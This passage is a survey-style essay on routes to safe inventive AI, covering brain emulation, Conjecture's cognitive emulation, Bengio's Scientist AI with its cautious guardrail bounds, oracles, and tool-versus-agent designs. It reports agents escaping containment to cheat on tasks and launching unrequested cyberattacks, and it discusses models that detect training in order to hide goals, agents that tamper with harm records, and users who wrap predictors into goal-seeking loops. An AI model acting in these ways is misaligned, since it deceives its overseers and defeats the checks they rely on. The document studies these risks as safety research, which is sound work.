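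If Chomsky is right, a rule that required a full explanation of human creativity would ban inventive AI forever. His argument is open to doubt, because a remark could have so many interacting causes that nobody can isolate them, as with the path of a leaf in the wind. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, a 2026 preprint in the Chomskyan tradition, replies that complexity alone doesn't explain why the remark suits the conversation. But language models also produce fluent remarks that suit the conversation, and researchers can inspect and alter the mechanism that produces them. Some cognitive scientists now regard these models as the first workable scientific account of the ability that Chomsky called a mystery.

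The preprint disagrees, because a language model's output remains tied to identifiable stimuli such as its prompt. It calls the models productive, meaning that they can combine given elements into new structures, but not creative. It counts even an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as productivity. This distinction may matter a great deal to the philosophy of mind, but it matters less to safety, because a poison designed in response to a prompt is just as toxic as one designed without a prompt.

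Chomsky's view is also compatible with a weaker precondition. He thinks scientists can study the capacity that generates sentences, even if they can't explain the choice of a particular one. If the precondition were only to understand the bounds of an inventive system, no one would have to explain that choice.

### Explaining how human values arise

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like the brain, wants scientists to understand human motives before they understand human learning. In his account, the brain has a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, which he thinks builds its model of the world with largely the same algorithm throughout. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives that make people enjoy food, dislike pain and look for friends.

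Byrnes fears that researchers will work out how the cortex learns and use that method to build powerful AI before anyone knows which drives to give it. He doesn't expect kindness to appear by itself. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns by planning ahead to earn rewards. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start helping the ghosts in Pac-Man. High-functioning sociopaths show that people can be competent without caring about others. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that are central to aggression, caring for young, and seeking company after isolation, and Byrnes expects the same to be true of humans.

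If designers understood these drives, they might be able to give an AI concern for people that carried over to unforeseen situations. That would help with value drift, in which a new concept forces a choice that old values don't settle. For example, someone might have to decide whether a computer copy of a person deserves moral concern. People who have never met such a copy can imagine one in different circumstances and notice when they start to care. An AI with similar instincts could extend its values this way too.

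An AI that can model human reasoning well enough to predict what people would decide could still be indifferent to those decisions, as a clever sociopath might be. Some suggest that an AI with this ability doesn't need human instincts, but designers would still have to make it act on its predictions.

Byrnes asked scientists to work on motives before they finished explaining the cortex, instead of calling for government regulation of large training runs, which he was unenthusiastic about at the time. He assumed that powerful AI would use something like the brain's learning algorithm, and that language models would not be capable of innovative science. Language models have since produced important new mathematics, which makes the second assumption harder to defend. They also learn about human values from human writing, without their developers having to understand the hypothalamus. His argument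 would regain much of its force if developers turned to more brain-like designs.

### Copying a brain before building other AI

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for building one. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon argued that emulations could be a platform for creating safe AI. The first digital minds would be copies of people whose character others already knew. They could work on AI safety, perhaps faster than ordinary people and in many copies, before anyone built a powerful mind from scratch.

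Supporters of this plan rely on human motives surviving the copying, which depends on whether the copy is a simulation or an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes this distinction from the 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked it about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An inventor often faces situations that no past record covers, so a developer who trusted the copy because of how the original person behaved would need an emulation.

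The copy would also have to learn, but most attempts so far leave this out by holding the strengths of the connections between neurons constant. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay built on rough estimates, says that a model of this kind may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but can't form new memories. It therefore couldn't do research. Scientists know much less about how connections change over hours and days than about how a neuron responds to a signal. The essay compares the likely effect of small errors in modeling these changes to that of long-term drug use. The emulated person would be recognizable, but might have a different personality and different emotional responses. The case for trusting an emulation therefore depends heavily on getting these changes right.

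Early emulations would also be expensive. The essay estimates that running one at normal human speed would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million by the end of 2026. One percent of that supply could run 20 emulated people. Twenty excellent researchers could be useful, but they would add little to the number of people already working on AI.

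### Building AI that reasons only as people do

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, proposes systems that copy human reasoning without copying the brain. Such systems would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers could build them with neural networks or ordinary code, as long as each part did what the corresponding human reasoning would do and had no hidden side effects.

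Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why. It wants developers to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it remains. Its example is the programming language Rust, which normally prevents unsafe uses of memory and makes programmers label any code that bypasses these checks. An emulated brain would fail this standard because its workings would be obscure, though people might trust it if they trusted the person and the copying process.

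Understanding human cognition would make it possible to limit what an AI can do. Laws and institutions assume that the people they govern have roughly human abilities, and they may fail if an AI exceeds those abilities without anyone noticing. Conjecture's test for whether a system is within the limit is to replace the people in any arrangement with cognitive emulations and check that the arrangement works much as before.

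The same limit would make the AI less valuable as an inventor. It could come up with ideas more easily than people do, but only the kinds of ideas people could reach. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could yet fully explain would be hard to reconcile with the aim. Developers would have to give up some discoveries to understand how the system makes the others.

Much of human reasoning may also be impossible to spell out. People can ride a bicycle or hold a polite conversation without being able to explain how, and trying to put a skill into words can make them worse at it. Conjecture accepts that human intuition is partly Magic. Leaving intuition out of an AI system might remove the source of many good ideas, but including it would require a component that nobody understood.

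Conjecture and Byrnes disagree about how much of human psychology to copy. Conjecture expects that designers can mostly leave out emotions, values and desires, and direct the remaining abilities at any task they choose. Byrnes thinks that people become good at mathematics partly because they want to think about it all the time, and that a machine would need motivation too. If he is right, an AI that reasoned like a person but had no motivation would not learn to invent.

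Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because it didn't want to help companies racing to build more powerful AI. Its later *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* presents the idea as workflows that users can read and edit. A readable workflow helps users find the step that went wrong, but if a step consists of asking a large language model for an answer, they still can't see how the model arrived at it. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* also says that if the design succeeded, competitors would have a reason to copy it and might not copy its safety properties.

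### How far brain science has come

Brain science has made most of its measurable progress on wiring maps, called connectomes. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them under a microscope and trace the neurons from one slice to the next. They record brain activity separately, in living animals. The table shows the state of both mapping and recording, and draws mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues.

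| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring map | Most activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About 50% of neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 166,691 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of neurons |
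| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

The fly figure comes from the largest map so far, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues published on 3 September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), sorts the neurons into 11,691 types. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes its team's part. Even with AI to trace the neurons, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

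But costs are falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price and $86 billion at the projected 2030 price. For a mouse, the most expensive step has been correcting the computer's mistakes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for the corrections. Newer AI methods have brought the cost of correction down to about that of imaging.

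A wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had a complete map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the worm faithfully. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls BAAIWorm the most advanced simulation of a whole organism, yet it reproduces basic movements and can't learn. The map shows which neurons connect, but little about how strong the connections are or the chemical signals that alter them. Zanichelli and colleagues add that researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual animal, and that they don't yet know which biological details an emulation needs.

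Claims about a virtual fruit fly illustrate the problem. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. The company's chief executive appeared to confirm online that it had uploaded a fly. A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly a work in progress and a first step. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, responded by asking for careful definitions and agreed tests of success, which matter because a fly that walks convincingly could be a good simulation without being an emulation.

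Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Researchers can use it to study how damage from a disease might spread, but it isn't a copy of a particular mouse's mind.

Some researchers hope to make AI safer without emulating a human brain. In 2024, Patrick Mineault and colleagues published a roadmap called *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They regard humans as a useful model because people can explore unfamiliar situations with some care, understand what others mean and cooperate. Their proposals include training AI on recordings of brain activity, working out what the brain's learning process rewards, and studying artificial networks with neuroscience methods. Developers could try these methods on existing AI systems without waiting for neuroscientists to explain the brain.

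Work since then has improved measurements of the brain more than understanding of it. Two of the roadmap's contributors, Niccolò Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov, later co-wrote the 2025 emulation report. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on it. The scanners can't distinguish individual neurons, so the model would not be a neuron-level emulation, but it might predict patterns of brain activity well, which could help researchers compare people with AI systems.

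Nobody is likely to finish a human emulation before AGI arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that even with AGI to help, an emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year. Engineers would still have to process tissue and test the method on animals. Requiring an emulation first would therefore mean halting other advanced AI for a long time, and developers could not shorten the wait much by spending more at the last minute.

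### Invention came before the explanation

AI learned to invent before anyone explained how people do it, which is strong evidence that the explanation isn't necessary for capability. Deutsch could answer that proving a given conjecture isn't the same as creating a new explanation, and people did choose the most famous problems that AI has solved. But the results are new and useful, which is enough to make safety a practical question.

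It is still unclear whether safety requires an explanation of human cognition. Engineers built steam engines long before physicists had a good theory of heat, and boilers kept exploding for decades after that theory existed. Much of the improvement in safety came from inspections, better materials and design rules. An AI might similarly need protections that come from studying the machine itself. Supporters of the precondition can reply that an AI able to work around its protections is harder to make safe than a boiler, and that human motives are the only ones people have seen restrain an intelligent agent.

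That reply is more convincing for AI that resembles people. A designer can learn little from the hypothalamus about a language model that has nothing like one, and a theory of human insight might not predict how such a model finds a proof. Brain research can still supply methods and comparisons. But to get the full benefit, developers would have to wait for the science and also choose a human-like design. They would give up the designs that now work best in return for a safety benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

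### Brain research could speed up AI

Research meant to make people ready for AI could also bring AI sooner. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another at a predictable time. Researchers trying to emulate a brain might learn enough to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person. Neuromorphic AI could arrive before the first emulation and lack the human motives that made emulation attractive. Even if emulation came first, people would later face a second transition, to artificial minds, though emulated researchers might help them prepare for it.

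Byrnes similarly worries that working out the cortex's learning algorithm would do almost nothing for alignment while making powerful AI easier to build. He would study the hypothalamus and brainstem first. Mapping projects don't follow that order, since the largest detailed maps of mouse and human brain tissue both come from the cortex.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on brain emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day on average, too little to worry about. The estimate is low because neuroscience now contributes little to AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. But an average can hide a rare, large effect, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing AGI forward by three years also works out at about a day. The estimate is therefore more reassuring about general support for the field than about a project aimed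 directly at the brain's learning algorithm.

### Human inventors are not reliably safe

People have studied one another for thousands of years, but human inventors still cause harm through malice, ambition and error. One reader of Conjecture's proposal disputed its claim that people know how to build safe systems out of humans. The reader wrote that nobody seems to know how to build a company or an economy whose most powerful leaders behave responsibly, and gave the race to build AI as an example.

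Conjecture values human reasoning because people know its usual failures and have ways of limiting the damage. It doesn't claim that humans are inherently aligned, or that a human-like mind would remain safe after a very long period of self-improvement, and it says that a careless or malicious user could still misuse a cognitive emulation. Its argument is reasonable for a system that works at human speed and in small numbers. But human institutions also rely on people getting tired, needing one another's help and being unable to copy themselves. An AI that reasoned like a person but had none of these limits would fall outside the experience that lets people manage human failures. Conjecture would therefore have to limit the system's speed and the number of copies, as well as how it thinks.

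Supporters of emulation can reply that developers could choose to copy someone with a long record of good conduct. That record would be some evidence of how the copy would behave, but the person would have earned it while other people could argue, refuse to help or intervene. Byrnes's approach offers more choice, since designers might include compassion and leave out the drive for dominance, but they would need to know how the drives work together. Byrnes warns that even curiosity could lead an AI to seek power, to make sure people could never leave it with nothing interesting to do.

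Good motives would not prevent honest mistakes. The chemists who introduced CFCs did not know that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer, and a complete theory of human kindness would not have helped them find out.

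## The case for AI that invents without pursuing goals

Some researchers would require an inventive AI to be designed without motives and to leave all actions to people, so that nobody has to choose motives for it. If this design works, people can have the inventions without first solving alignment, because the system has no aims that could go wrong.

The best-known supporter of this view is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025), he writes that he expected human-level AI to be decades away until ChatGPT changed his mind in January 2023. Later in 2023, in the blog post *AI Scientists*, he described a system modelled on a physicist who reads everything but never runs experiments. The system would write theories, and people would decide what to do with them. He suggested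 banning powerful autonomous AI unless its builders prove it safe. He wrote about the dangers of AI agents again in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), after agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had launched cyberattacks nobody asked for.

### What turns a system into an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) names three properties of an agent: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. The paper argues that most dangers of losing control of an AI arise only if the AI has all three. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may have intelligence and goals but can't act on them because they can't move. Bengio's design, Scientist AI, is intelligent but meant to have no goals. Its only action is to report probabilities, which gives people some protection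 if it develops goals anyway.

A system has a goal in this sense if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A spam filter that only estimates how likely each message is to be spam has no preference, but it gains one if its designers give one kind of message twice as much weight as the other. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares the kind of predictor he wants to the laws of physics, which favour no particular outcome.

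Language models are a harder case. A model trained only to predict human text has no preferred outcome, but it learns to imitate writers who had goals. Developers add further goals when they reward answers that people like.

### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and the inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both follow Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating probabilities on new evidence. For a theory τ and data D, the rule is

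P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

P(τ) is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, P(D | τ) is the probability the theory assigns to the data, and P(τ | D) is the theory's probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. If two theories predict the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one is 1,024 times less probable.

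To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the inference machine averages over all the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(Y | X, τ).

Suppose one theory of a disease has a probability of 0.6 and implies that a drug has a 90% chance of working, while its only rival has a probability of 0.4 and implies a 20% chance. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, or 62%. Ordinary training could leave a network relying on the first theory alone and answering 90%. Bengio wants calibrated answers, meaning that events given a 62% chance should happen about 62% of the time.

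Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks would approximate both calculations. Having two parts makes this easier. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can practise on as many games as the rules can generate. Similarly, a short scientific theory could generate unlimited practice questions for the inference machine, so developers could improve its answers with more computing power, even without more data.

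With perfect training, the system would give the one correct probability for each question, so it could not choose answers for their effects. A real system would only approximate this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

The system also has to learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. It therefore treats each sentence as something a person wrote, possibly because it is true and possibly for another reason. If a company's website calls a product safe, the product may be safe, or the company may want to sell it. The system would also start afresh with every question, so that it could not pursue a plan from one answer to the next. Publishing an election forecast can change the result, so people could ask the system to predict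 the result assuming that nobody will read its forecast.

### A cautious limit on risk

Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail on AI systems that do have goals. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would break a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, because a more capable agent might find a way around it.

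An average over theories can hide a serious danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member is in the minority, a vote will overrule the warning. Their guardrail instead multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. If τ̃ is this cautious theory, τ* is the true one and x is the proposed action, then

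P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D).

The true risk is therefore no higher than the cautious theory's own estimate. Suppose that there are only two theories.

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the theory | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of harm it predicts | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, about 0.031. With a limit of 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. Theory B has the larger product, so the cautious bound is B's estimate of 0.3, and a guardrail that uses the bound blocks the action. In an earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio compared the product with the limit. That test would also allow the action, because B's product is 0.03.

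The proof of the bound requires enough data, drawn independently from one unchanging source, and a set of candidate theories that includes the true one. An agent's experiences are not independent, because each action affects what it sees next. For that case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. Theory B has a probability of 0.1, and the combined probability of B and the theories above it is 1, so B stays if α is 0.1 or less.

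This version guarantees safety only if α is very small. To be 95% sure of never dropping the true theory, the designer must set α below 5% of the true theory's probability before any data. If that probability was 0.5, α must be under 0.025. But a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻³¹ before any data, so α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would then have to take into account theories with almost no support, and some of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

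An experiment in the same paper shows this trade-off on a small scale. A program chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. The setup imitates a user whose profits conflict with safety. Over 10,000 runs of up to 25 choices, a program with a very small α rejected almost every option, so explosions were rare but it earned little. An α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the cautious rule performed much like the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment also shows that limiting the risk of each action can still leave a high total risk, since a 10% risk on every choice gives a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 choices.

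An agent might also tamper with the record of harm instead of avoiding harm. While the record is accurate, no data can distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about recorded harm. With a small enough α, the cautious rule is likely to keep both theories, so it could flag the first attempt at tampering before the record stops matching the actual harm.

The bound can fail if the system has never considered the true theory. Bengio regards this as the most serious kind of error, because sampling from the theories a network already favours won't reveal the gap. He proposes having the AI read every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people had also missed. That would not have helped with CFCs, because nobody had foreseen their danger. The bound offers the least assurance where the literature is thinnest, and an inventive system will often work in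 those areas.

### What LawZero has shown

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main result so far is a formal safety case for the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released on 2 July 2026.

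The argument relies on consequence invariance, which means that training scores a prediction on how well it fits the evidence and never on what happens after someone uses it. Chatbot developers, by contrast, train their models to please. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches a model to "care" about the effects of its answers, which can lead to flattery and to goals nobody intended.

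To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to give coordinated dishonest answers to many separate questions. Training does not encourage this and penalizes the errors it would require. The safety case concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits this conclusion to hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any larger agent that people build around the predictor.

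LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In late July 2026, it announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. Its experiments on existing language models give reason for caution. In a 2026 study on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, while the model read one of several sentences. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Switching parts off is also a common training technique, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained, and a model with hidden goals could use that information to behave well only during training.

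The safety case covers prediction in more detail than invention. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, adds a generator for creative thought and a neutral estimator that checks its ideas. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues put any agency that creative thought requires into separate code, which people can inspect and the predictor can block. LawZero therefore accepts that invention may need some agency. The safety of the whole system would depend on whether the predictor could judge ideas that were new both to it and to people. LawZero has not yet shown that such a system can match the language models that produced the proofs of 2026.

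### Earlier designs and what they leave out

An AI that only answers questions is called an oracle, and the idea is older than Scientist AI. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that the oracle wants to escape and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead to its release. One solution it proposes is to let the oracle choose only from a list of answers that people already have good reason to think are safe. This could work for choosing among known treatments. But a choice from a list of 1,000 answers conveys only about ten bits of information, and nobody can put an unknown theory on the list, so the method is nearly useless for invention.

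K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wanted to limit what an AI knows. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) assumes that AI can already improve AI, that nobody understands its inner workings, and that people will use it anyway. Developers would have the AI write the smallest program that can still learn any subject (MDL stands for "minimum description length"). This program would leave out vocabulary, which takes up space and is easy to teach later, and it couldn't guess the words of Klingon, however intelligent it was. It would also leave out any plans for the outside world, since those depend on facts that a general learner doesn't need.

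Developers would then teach each copy one speciality and control what information it received. For example, a copy could become superhuman at designing hypersonic aircraft without learning anything about politics. Restoring the copy to its starting state after every task would stop it from accumulating knowledge.

Drexler would combine such specialists into an engineering system. One program would discuss the user's needs, and another would turn them into a physical specification. Others would generate designs and test them in simulation, and a catalogue would store the best ones for later use. The system could be highly inventive even though each part had little knowledge. He admits that combining safe parts could still produce a dangerous system, and that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum. AI companies have moved away from this approach by training general models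 on text about nearly everything.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some develop new services. AI could then improve very quickly without any single system redesigning itself or pursuing a long-term goal. People could inspect the work and intervene at many points, unless they removed those checks to save time.

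Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, included a design called STEM AI in a 2020 survey of proposals for safe advanced AI. Developers would train the system only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and exclude information about people. A system that doesn't understand people would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. It could still work on proofs, materials or engines, but it would be less useful for research on human behaviour. Its knowledge of chemistry would also be enough to make some of its output dangerous. The filter might miss some information about people, because scientific papers contain traces of the people who wrote them. Drexler points out that it can be hard to judge what a capable learner will infer from its data.

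Yudkowsky's known-algorithm non-self-improving agent differs from the other designs because it may have goals and act on them. Its builders understand the algorithms it runs on, and it does not extensively rewrite itself. It could get its power from a very large number of computers, and people would monitor the problems it worked on. The limit on self-rewriting reduces Benson-Tilsen's worry that a mind will discard the features people have studied, although the agent would still change as it learned. Its builders might also understand its algorithms without knowing what it had learned, just as developers of neural networks know exactly how they train them but can explain only a small part of what the finished networks do.

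### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why people who worried about AI assumed that it would be an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could be a tool of the same kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a driver can easily judge a route, but people may be unable to judge a plan with complicated effects. He added that someone still has to decide which effects the tool should show them.

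A pure tool is harder to imagine in science, because someone has to choose the experiments. Bengio's first version did not cover experiments. The 2025 version ranks them by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the theories. When two theories are equally likely, an experiment yields no information about which is right if they predict the same result, and one bit, the most possible in this case, if they predict opposite results. The system calculates these figures from its own theories, and people decide whether to run the experiment.

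This is a fair reply as long as people actually choose which experiments to run. If a laboratory automatically ran whichever experiment ranked first, the laboratory and the system together would be an agent that seeks information. An informative experiment can also be dangerous. For example, releasing a virus may be the quickest way to find out whether it spreads between people. Bengio and colleagues would use the guardrail to filter the experiments, so the safety of the research would again depend on the guardrail's estimates of harm.

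Users could also turn the tool into an agent. A short program could query the predictor about what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and repeat. The loop would then pursue a goal even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that a second copy of Scientist AI should block dangerous questions and answers. This guardrail would not stop a user who can remove it, and Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures must be combined with security, laws and treaties. They also suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails attached, would be a good starting point for a safer agent, so they see the design without goals partly as a way to reach safe agents later.

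People will have strong reasons to build such loops. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outperform tools. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and it can learn faster because it chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run. Bengio and colleagues reply that much scientific progress needs no agent, and point to AI that predicts protein shapes.

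The proofs of 2026 support both sides. The models needed no power to act in the world, but they had to choose what to try next, which is the kind of choice Branwen had in mind. The proofs therefore don't show that AI can invent without anything resembling a goal. Agents probably have a larger advantage in laboratory science, where results take days and a person may have to approve every step.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described in 2020 how a tool could cause a disaster even if it worked perfectly. In his example, a user asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, and the user publishes it. The AI could have told the user that the generator was easy to turn into a bomb, but the user never asked. The safety of such a tool depends on its user asking the right questions, and people who ask for a new invention are unlikely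 to know what those questions are.

Bengio's guardrail is a partial answer, because it would check for harm every time, whether or not the user thought of it. The check would have to cover what strangers might do with the design after publication, as well as whether the generator runs safely. It would also need a limit that blocks the garage reactor without blocking most of chemistry. The guardrail could reduce the number of questions people forget, but someone would still have to choose what counts as harm and how much to accept.

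A search strong enough to find deep ideas may contain a planner that nobody designed. A network that looks for a long proof has to divide the problem into parts, keep track of them and drop approaches that fail. These are the skills of an agent, and training could produce them even if developers reward only accurate answers. Bengio and colleagues think such a system is unlikely to hide an agenda, because an agenda would make a theory longer and so less probable, and would use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions.

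Their reply is more convincing for plans that don't improve accuracy than for plans that do. A planner that helps to find proofs improves accuracy, so training would tend to keep it, and the danger would then depend on whether the planning stayed within mathematics. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this, and experiments can do more than the design to settle whether goals appear. LawZero's division of labour moves the creative work out of the predictor, so inspectors would at least know where to look. But if the separate code gets its ideas from a large neural network, inspectors could read every line of the code and still miss a planner inside the network.

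## The case for letting AI explore under limits matched to the stakes

Some researchers want AI to explore without a fixed objective, and they accept that it will surprise them. They would limit the system loosely where a mistake would do little harm, as in art or games, and tightly where it could injure people or do lasting damage. Developers would test these safeguards before wide deployment and keep testing them for as long as the system ran. These researchers don't require a finished theory of minds or a machine without motives before exploration begins.

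### Creativity against control

The idea has roots in artificial life, a field that studies programs evolving in digital worlds. In one such world, Tierra, programs that copied themselves shared a computer's memory, and evolution produced parasites and then parasites of those parasites, neither of which anyone had asked for. As machine-learning researchers began to borrow these methods, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) whether anyone could control this kind of open-ended search without losing what made it creative.

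They distinguish three levels at which a search can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including the unstated wish that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the agents produced by the search themselves pursue.

In directed search, what the designer wants is usually close to what the search explicitly rewards. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy. But someone who hopes open-ended search will produce general intelligence has to guess which pressures might lead to it, such as the need to survive among competitors. The designer is then more like the regulator of an economy than the designer of a product, with much less control over the result.

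Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the levels by treating biological evolution as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentives, survival and reproduction, have no obvious connection to that objective, yet humans appeared. Humans also have incentives of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire. These once led fairly reliably to survival and children, but people now use birth control, and in rich countries more die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

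Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that it may even be desirable for the agents an open-ended search produces to outgrow the incentives that produced them. They point out that much of what people value comes from a similar gap between goals and incentives, since love, justice and intellectual work would largely disappear if humans devoted themselves to having as many descendants as possible. Safety researchers usually treat such a gap as a failure.

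The example supports the opposite lesson just as well. A designer who wanted only reproduction would regard humans who use contraceptives as a failed product. People approve of how evolution turned out because they are the agents it produced, but with AI they would be the designers. Ecoffet and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They write that the safety of an AI created this way may depend on whether it respects the moral worth of humans, and that nobody knows how likely evolution was to produce agents with moral values like ours.

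Ecoffet and colleagues show the tension between creativity and control by comparing two societies trying to develop the same technology. In the free society, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the controlled one, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and who may know the results. The controlled society would probably make slow progress, while the free one might discover and publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. They don't say which society is better, because they think nobody yet knows how to design a system of innovation that gets most of the benefit at little risk.

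Past attempts to direct living things had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders chose the parents of each generation, but nobody could choose which toads bred after their release. This suggests that control is easier while people can still select what survives, which is an argument for keeping an open-ended system enclosed at first.

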